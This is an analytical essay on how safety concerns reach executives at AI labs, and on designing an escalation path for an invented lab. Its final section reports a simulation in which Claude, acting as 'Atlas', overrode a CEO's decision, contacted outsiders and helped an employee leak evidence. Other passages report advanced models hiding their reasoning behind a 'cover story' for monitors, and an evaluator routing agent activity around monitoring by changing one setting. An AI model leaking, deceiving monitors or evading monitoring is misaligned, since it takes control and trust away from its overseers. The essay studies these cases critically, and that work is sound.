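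Employees had a more direct effect on a planned donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, which some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that he had dropped the plan by the beginning of October. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from staff, drawing on internal Slack messages. Its account begins on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post about AI policy.

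Researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, very late, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had "a lot of debate", which it considered good, but ultimately based its policy positions on what it was seeing in its own technology. Another possible reason, according to Curi, is that executives were already adapting to a political backlash and expected some regulation whatever they did.

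The Slack protest resembles how a health care team that Satterstrom and colleagues studied revived rejected ideas. But the argument seems to have gone on for months, and an engineer with two weeks before a launch doesn't have that long.

Much of this influence also depends on how hard the employees are to replace. Competition for the best researchers had driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep such people. Being hard to replace gives a few staff the security that most of Nokia's middle managers lacked, but it doesn't protect contractors who label data.

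In September 2025, more than 30 current and former staff who reviewed and labelled content at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported that its model Grok had produced sexual abuse material involving children at users' request. AIWI, which includes this case in a collection of insiders' accounts, says xAI's own safety team had also raised concerns about such material internally and that the company did not act on them. AIWI did not ask any of the companies in its collection for their side, so this is the insiders' version. If it is right, the people closest to one of the most serious problems had far less influence than star researchers have at OpenAI.

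Employees have also supported a competitor. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of people urged their own companies to keep refusing Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Such a letter can be uncomfortable for a manager at either company, but it can also help show a customer that refusing is not one executive's whim.

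### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

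Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that people at Anthropic believe no competitor would be as careful, and that Anthropic therefore has the best chance of making very powerful AI safe if it gets there first. Coxon did not describe Anthropic as a company where warnings fail to reach the top.

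Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

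If Marks is right, this general fear gets stronger towards the top of the company, the opposite of what filtering would produce. But executives can believe that AI may kill everyone and still not know about a particular failed test. Concern about the technology as a whole is easy to pass upwards because raising it accuses nobody and delays nothing. It is much harder to get "My team's monitoring missed four of the last fifty incidents" past a director. Agreement about the general danger might even hide this gap, since an executive who worries about AI every day may feel well informed.

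Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Neither Nolan nor Huamani mentions whether Coxon had first taken a specific proposal to his managers, so his resignation can't show how Anthropic handles such proposals. The public support from Hubinger and Marks is better evidence about the company, because both still had something to lose. But both had senior jobs, and a new engineer might be less confident about giving such support publicly.

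### Are executives out of touch?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees at several leading AI companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared these executives would choose profits over safety.

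OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began during training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so that it could improve security.

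These replies describe what the companies are doing about the danger but don't address the complaint about executives, which could mean at least two things. The employees may have meant filtering, where executives read summaries that show the worst results as a green row, or overruling, where executives read the full results and judge the risk differently from the researchers. Mills does not report which they meant.

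Marks' claim that senior people worry most seems to contradict these employees. But he was writing about one company, and senior researchers are not necessarily the executives who set release dates. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei had written an essay about pacing it. Both had very likely heard the general concern, though employees could still reasonably think that the two executives' decisions didn't match it.

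The report also describes a danger that may go unreported because nobody sees it. Researchers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An engineer can't report a failure that the model has concealed, even if the engineer feels safe speaking up and can easily reach the chief executive. This is why the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed considered it so important to keep that reasoning readable.

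More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it is a small fraction of the thousands of people at the two companies, and some of the sources may not work at either. Alarmed people also have more reason to call a journalist than satisfied people do.

### How the cases became public

| Case | How outsiders know about it | What happened to the concern | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
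| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's own account | Overruled | How many testers objected and who decided |
| Tumbler Ridge account | Press reports, then OpenAI | Overruled | How many similar accounts staff had flagged |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A press report that OpenAI confirmed | Prevailed | Whether anyone argued for release |
| Three dismissals | Press reports, then both sides | Disputed | What OpenAI's investigation found |
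| Brockman's donation | Press reports and internal messages | Amplified, then prevailed | Whether he would have dropped it anyway |
| Coxon's resignation | Coxon's own posts | Leaders apparently shared it but continued | Whether he first made a specific proposal |

None of these is a clear case of silence or filtering, but either could be common at AI companies without becoming public. If someone never mentions a failed test, there is nothing to leak, and an engineer may never see how a manager summarised a result. No commission has questioned people at every level of an AI company, as one did after Challenger.

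AIWI's collection has a similar bias, because people whose warnings achieve nothing are less likely to become well known. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involve named people, all of whom had tried internal channels first, and AIWI links each of these cases to some change at the company. The other 16 involve anonymous people who spoke through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five, which may reflect worse problems there, more attention from reporters or staff who are more willing to talk.

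Leaks may also become rarer. In one of AIWI's anonymous cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a special version of ChatGPT access to employees' Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with internal communications and work out who could have seen the leaked information. Companies need to protect secrets, but employees who know about such a tool will be more hesitant to tell a journalist about a safety problem.

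Former employees are another important source, but some have had reason to stay quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this put at risk shares worth about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. AIWI cites a claim that similar agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. OpenAI said that year that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. Departing employees who believed they could lose their shares still had a strong reason to say nothing, so the absence of complaints from that period is hard to interpret.

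Official investigators could see more than journalists can. The Straits Times reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad inquiry into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of September 2026, though its scope was unclear. If investigators obtain both the test reports and the summaries that executives read, they could compare them.

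## How could an AI lab build an escalation path that survives growth?

None of the published rules guarantees the stop-button engineer a decision before the launch or keeps the route short as a company grows. To do both, a lab would need an *escalation path*, a defined sequence of people a concern can reach, with duties and a time limit for each. An invented lab that grows from 1,000 to 8,000 people can show how one might work. Its numbers are all assumptions, and a real lab would have to replace them with its own.

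In a hypothetical lab, eight executives report to the chief executive, and every manager below them also has eight direct reports. At 1,000 people, two managers separate an engineer from the executive who can delay a launch. At 8,000, there are three. If each manager passes on 70 per cent of the concerns they receive, the share that reaches the executive drops from 49 to 34 per cent.

### Two hops at any size

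The lab can't keep the management line short without overloading its managers, so it builds a separate route of fixed length. Anyone can send a concern, anonymously if they like, to a *concerns desk*, a team of technically trained reviewers who don't work for any product group. If a reviewer can't settle the concern, it goes to the *launch owner*, the executive who can delay that product. The launch owner is two hops away whether the lab employs 1,000 people or 8,000. A third hop leads to a *duty director*, a member of the board's safety committee who is on call that month.

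Most people will still tell their manager first, and a manager with no power to act can forward the concern to the desk. If the desk delivers 70 per cent of concerns and its failures are independent of the managers', the two routes together get 85 per cent of concerns to the launch owner when the organisation has 1,000 people and 80 per cent when it has 8,000.

| Who has the concern | Time limit | If nobody answers in time |
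|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 3 working days | It goes to the launch owner |
| Launch owner | 3 working days | It goes to the duty director |
| Duty director | 2 working days | The launch waits |

The limits add up to eight working days, which leaves two working days to spare if someone raises a concern two weeks before a launch. When a limit expires, software forwards the concern, so the engineer doesn't have to decide whether to go over somebody's head, which many employees believe they should never do.

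A reviewer who closes a concern has to tell the sender why, and the sender can then insist, one time, that the launch owner see it. The launch can't go ahead while a concern about it is open, but the launch owner can end the wait at any time by writing a decision, including a decision to launch. Most false alarms will therefore take a page of writing to resolve, without making the launch miss its date.

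The lab makes an exception for irreversible harm outside the company, such as the permanent loss of a customer's files. If the launch owner rejects such a concern, the duty director must see the rejection before the launch and can overrule it. Few AI companies describe anything similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of 12 companies. OpenAI tied for the highest score, partly because its board can reverse a decision. A committee that meets once a quarter would struggle to use that power on a launch two weeks away, so the invented lab keeps a director on call.

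### Roles that outlast the people in them

The path names posts, and a register shows who currently holds each post and who the deputy is. If everyone, including deputies, is away one working day in ten and their absences are unrelated, the reviewer or the launch owner would be away for 19 per cent of concerns. With deputies, at least one of those two posts would be uncovered for only 2 per cent.

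A reorganisation can remove an executive and their deputy in the same week, so the lab also needs a handover rule. An executive's transfer takes effect only when the successor has signed to take over every open concern, and the time limits keep running during the handover. The signature also addresses a problem that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes, where two teams each wrongly assume the other is handling a risk.

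### What the launch owner reads and writes

The sender's own words, up to a page, stay at the top of every summary. The sender sees each summary before it goes up and can correct it. In the stop-button case, "Cause unknown, could be the test equipment" would appear directly above the director's green row, and the launch owner could see that they don't match.

Every launch paper also has a dissent page, which lists open concerns and those the launch owner has rejected. Anyone who worked on the product can add an objection. If the page is empty, the project manager has to list the people they asked for objections, since people who would never start a formal dispute may answer a direct question.

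The launch owner's reply has to contain the decision, the reasons for it and an observation that would change it. For the stop button it might read: "We will release to fifty customers with full backups. A second set of equipment showed no failures in 1,000 runs. We will withdraw the agent if it deletes anything more than a second after a customer presses stop." The engineer can check each statement. A later change to the stop control reopens the concern automatically, so nobody has to remember it. At Boeing, somebody would have had to remember the earlier concern when MCAS became more powerful.

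### How many reviewers the desk needs

No AI lab publishes how many safety concerns its staff raise, so any estimate has to borrow a rate from elsewhere. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* gives a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees for organisations that track reports from every source, including conversations with managers. At that rate, a lab would receive about 24 reports a year with 1,000 employees and 189 with 8,000. Nearly half of all reports in the data were about workplace conduct, which the desk would hand to human resources.

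The NAVEX figures are an unreliable guide to how the reporting rate changes with company size. They exclude organisations with fewer than ten reports a year, so a company of 1,000 people is included only if it receives at least one report per 100 people. This raises the median for small companies.

A desk that invites half-formed doubts about tests should also receive far more reports than a misconduct hotline does, so the invented lab plans for ten concerns per 100 people. It assumes that each concern takes a reviewer 12 hours, including follow-up, and that a reviewer has 1,200 hours a year for this work. One reviewer can then finish at most 100 concerns a year, and the lab plans for 80.

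| Staff | Concerns a year | Reviewers needed | Left over after a year if there are only two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2 | None |
| 2,000 | 200 | 3 | A few |
| 4,000 | 400 | 5 | About 200 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 10 | About 600 |

The spare capacity matters because concerns arrive unevenly. At 8,000 people, eight reviewers would have just enough hours for the expected work, but under a standard queueing model their backlog would keep growing if concerns arrived at random and some took much longer than others. With nine reviewers, a concern would wait a little over a day and a half on average before review began, and with ten, about half a day.

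In a lab of 8,000 people, if one concern in five goes on to a launch owner, each of the eight executives gets about 20 a year. If one in ten of those goes further, the duty directors see 16 a year between them. These numbers are manageable, but they depend on the reviewers.

Suppose the lab reaches 8,000 people and still has two reviewers. Without time limits, about 50 concerns would be waiting after the first month, and a new one would wait three months for review. With time limits, the software would forward the unread concerns to the launch owners, who would each get about 80 per year instead of 20, most of them unsorted. The owners would probably start approving launches without reading the concerns. Automatic escalation keeps a slow reviewer from holding up concerns, but the lab still needs enough reviewers to sort them.

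This happened at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that investigates retaliation against many kinds of whistleblowers. Between the 2014 and 2018 fiscal years, complaints rose from 7,408 to 9,566 while the number of investigators fell from 100 to 76, according to the National Law Review. Complaints per investigator rose by 70 per cent. In 2018 OSHA closed 15 per cent fewer investigations than the year before.

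Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2020) reports that the average investigation took 150 days in 2010 and 279 days by March 2020. Investigators told the Department of Labor OIG, the department's internal watchdog, that nobody should have more than 20 open cases, but actual caseloads ranged from 19 to 45, according to Whistleblower Network News. Investigators also said they had put off work on open cases to screen new complaints, so a rush of complaints slowed existing cases too.

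OSHA's cases are legal disputes that take months, so its figures don't transfer directly to a desk that answers within days. But the invented lab can avoid a similar shortage of reviewers by writing a ratio into its hiring plan. For every 800 staff it plans to add, the lab first hires one more reviewer. Each week, one reviewer only reads new concerns while the others work on open ones.

### Auditors who report to the board

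Reviewers can become as reluctant to pass on bad news as any manager, so somebody outside the management line has to check their work and give staff a way to raise concerns without going through them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes giving this job to internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives' reports of how large a risk is. The auditors tell the board how far it can trust those reports.

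Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer whose research lead threatens to dismiss anyone who objects to a release could go to the auditors, who could take the case to the board. Confidentiality would be less of a problem than with an outsider. Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function. Listed companies usually have one, so labs that sell shares to the public may well add one too. However, internal audit has traditionally focused on finance, and few people know both auditing and AI.

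Little evidence supports this proposal. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* acknowledges that its case for a similar arrangement is theoretical. It also notes complaints from other industries that internal auditors step in too late and side with management.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. They consider escalation and decision rights the cheapest to audit, because auditors mostly need interviews and documents. They suggest that a yearly check is usually enough because these arrangements seldom change.

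That last assumption doesn't fit a company that reorganises several times a year. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that rapid hiring, such as Anthropic's doubling to 1,300 people, can make findings out of date before the next audit. The invented lab therefore audits its escalation path after any reorganisation that moves a launch owner and each time headcount grows by half, which happens five times between 1,000 and 8,000 people. More frequent audits would risk what Gomez and colleagues, following Schuett, call "assurance fatigue".

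Auditors would be too slow to decide a live concern, since even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Their job is to check whether the desk works and, if someone doesn't trust the desk, to take that person's concern straight to a duty director.

### Evaluators who work inside the lab

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators a desk in the lab's offices and access similar to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring. It also found a bug that left some activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours, but METR's report doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

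Charnock and colleagues suggest an order for such cases, and are frank about the weakness of each step:

| Who hears the evaluators' concern | What this adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A senior employee responsible for safety | Somebody has to answer for the response | That person may play it down or lack the authority to act |
| The board or another oversight body | It can overrule management | It may not be independent or powerful enough |
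| A government body, in exceptional cases | It may be able to investigate and force changes | Companies may refuse to host evaluators on these terms |

They leave open what should trigger each step, and time limits could settle much of that. In the invented lab, an evaluator's concern goes to the duty director if the launch owner hasn't answered in three working days or has rejected a warning of irreversible harm. It goes to the government only if the director also rejects it and the evaluators think the danger is imminent. Nobody can stop a concern by not replying, though people will still argue about what counts as "imminent", as the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

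Embedded evaluators might also hear concerns that staff let slip but haven't raised with management. Charnock and colleagues list this among the drawbacks for the company, but it is one of the main benefits if the company wants to know what its employees are keeping quiet about. Employees may censor themselves around evaluators, though, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, especially if they aren't sure what they are allowed to discuss.

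Korbak and colleagues, the researchers OpenAI dismissed, asked the company to remove that uncertainty. The proposals for auditors and evaluators mostly cover what the company owes these outsiders, and give less help to employees who want to answer their questions. The invented lab publishes a list of what staff may share with which organisations. If staff ask to share anything else, a named lawyer must reply within one working day, and the lab can't discipline anyone for following a written permission.

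### Planting test reports

An escalation path can look complete on paper and still not work. In *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), the Harvard researcher Soltes describes sending four invented inquiries about misconduct to nearly 250 companies. More than 90 per cent of the companies replied in good time, but a fifth had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. A company that studies only the reports it receives would miss these obstacles, because it has no record of the people who couldn't get through.

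A prompt reply can still be careless. When the inquiry was about bribery, companies that Soltes expected to have weak controls were willing to let the sender go ahead without asking for more information. Soltes also quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who found that more than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to the same theft. The company lost over $100,000, but might have lost only $7,000 had it investigated the first call properly.

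The invented lab's auditors run similar tests on their own company. They write realistic concerns, each with a distinctive detail such as "3 of 200 runs", and send some of them to the desk. Volunteer engineers take others to their managers. The auditors record how long each handoff takes and whether the detail reaches the end, and they call off the test before anybody delays a launch.

A small number of tests gives only weak evidence that reports get through. If the auditors plant 20 reports in a year and all 20 arrive, the true loss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If they plant 60 and all arrive, the upper limit is about 5 per cent. Larger labs can absorb more tests. At 1,000 people, 20 test reports would add a fifth to the desk's work. At 8,000, 60 would add less than a tenth, though the lab would still need an eleventh reviewer.

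Managers may feel that the company is trying to trap them. To reduce that suspicion, the auditors announce in advance that tests will happen, tell each manager afterwards, and publish results by level of management without naming anyone. The tests also can't measure how often employees stay silent, because the volunteers are instructed to speak. To measure that, the lab needs to run surveys or compare the failures in its test logs with the concerns that reach the desk. US Justice Department guidance from 2020, quoted by JD Supra, already includes the question of whether companies test how their reporting systems work for employees.

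### Delay, leaks and box-ticking

The path lets any employee hold up a launch, and executives will object to that. Schuett concedes that internal audit might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months OpenAI had already spent on safety work. The invented lab's path is faster because it deals with one concern at a time, and because the launch owner can usually end the wait with a written answer. Someone who dislikes a product could still file a new concern every week. Unless a repeat brings new evidence, reviewers therefore add it to the existing concern without restarting the time limits.

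Leaks are harder to prevent. A database of unresolved dangers would be very useful to a thief or a competitor, and a written dissent could turn up in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues warn that sharing board minutes and incident reports with evaluators may let a court demand them. Lawyers may therefore advise executives to write less. The lab can keep dangerous technical details in a restricted annex, log who opens it, and let evaluators read it only on company computers. But it shouldn't restrict the basic record that a concern exists, who has it and when an answer is due, because the sender needs those facts to notice that something has gone wrong.

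A rule that requires written reasons can also produce very bad reasons. A launch owner who wants to launch on Friday can write "risk reviewed and accepted" in ten seconds. Similarly, a reviewer at the desk can close concerns on the third day just to meet the time limit. The right documents alone offer little protection. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies when hackers broke in through known weaknesses in 2017.

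Each quarter, the auditors could pick 20 decisions at random and ask each sender whether the answer addressed their concern. A sender may be unhappy only because the answer was no, so the auditors should also read each concern and its answer themselves. If most of the answers would fit any concern, the launch owners are treating them as a formality.

### Executives who are the problem

A concern may be about the executive who would normally decide it. In the invented lab, people whose decisions or conduct are in question can't review the concern, summarise it or choose who does. The reviewers' pay and promotion don't depend on any launch owner, and only the board can dismiss the head of the desk. Six months and a year after someone raises a concern, an auditor compares that person's pay, rating and assignments with those of similar colleagues. The auditor can't make this comparison for anonymous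 senders, who are protected mainly by their anonymity.

Formal independence may not be enough. Schuett points out that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that staying independent is a constant struggle. If a lab's employees own valuable shares, even a reviewer with a protected job has a financial reason to want a launch to succeed.

The board may also be unable to enforce its decisions. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, but some of them had to resign after protests from inside and outside the company. Schuett doubts that anyone can tell what internal auditors would have changed. Auditors might have given the directors better evidence, but they couldn't have made employees and investors accept the decision.

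Even if every part of the path works, the launch owner can read and understand the engineer's own words and still launch, and the duty director can agree. A procedure can't force people to judge well, but this one can ensure that they know about the danger, so nobody can later call the result a surprise, and that they give reasons others can examine.

### When an AI agent raises the concern

AI agents now do much of the technical work at labs, so they will often be the first to come across a bad test result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’: Claude disobeyed Anthropic CEO in simulations* (2026) describes a simulation of this from research Anthropic published in July 2026. Researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, in a fictional Anthropic safety team and gave it access to messages and research files. Its instructions included doing the right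 thing "even when it's hard".

Atlas found conflicting results in a safety test of a new model. It told the team, then emailed a fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas wrote back that the decision was his to make. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

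Until the chief executive answered, Atlas had done roughly what a lab would want from an employee. But Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called what followed "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical, and asked who would be accountable for it. An employee who leaks can explain the decision in court and bear the consequences, but an AI agent can't. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, objected that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The simulation shows that this behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in a real office.

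The invented lab lets agents send concerns only to the desk. They can't contact outsiders or recruit employees to do so for them. A reviewer or another employee has to adopt an agent's concern before the time limits start, and that person can then appeal or dissent like anyone else. Embedded evaluators can read the concerns nobody adopted, so a reviewer can't hide an inconvenient one just because it came from a machine.

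The number of concerns may be the bigger problem. If each of the 8,000 employees used five agents and each agent reported as often as a person, the desk would receive another 4,000 concerns a year and need 50 more reviewers. Software could group the duplicates, but the auditors would then have another filter to test. Researchers could also rerun the Atlas simulation with a desk and a duty director to see whether the model still leaks after both have answered.
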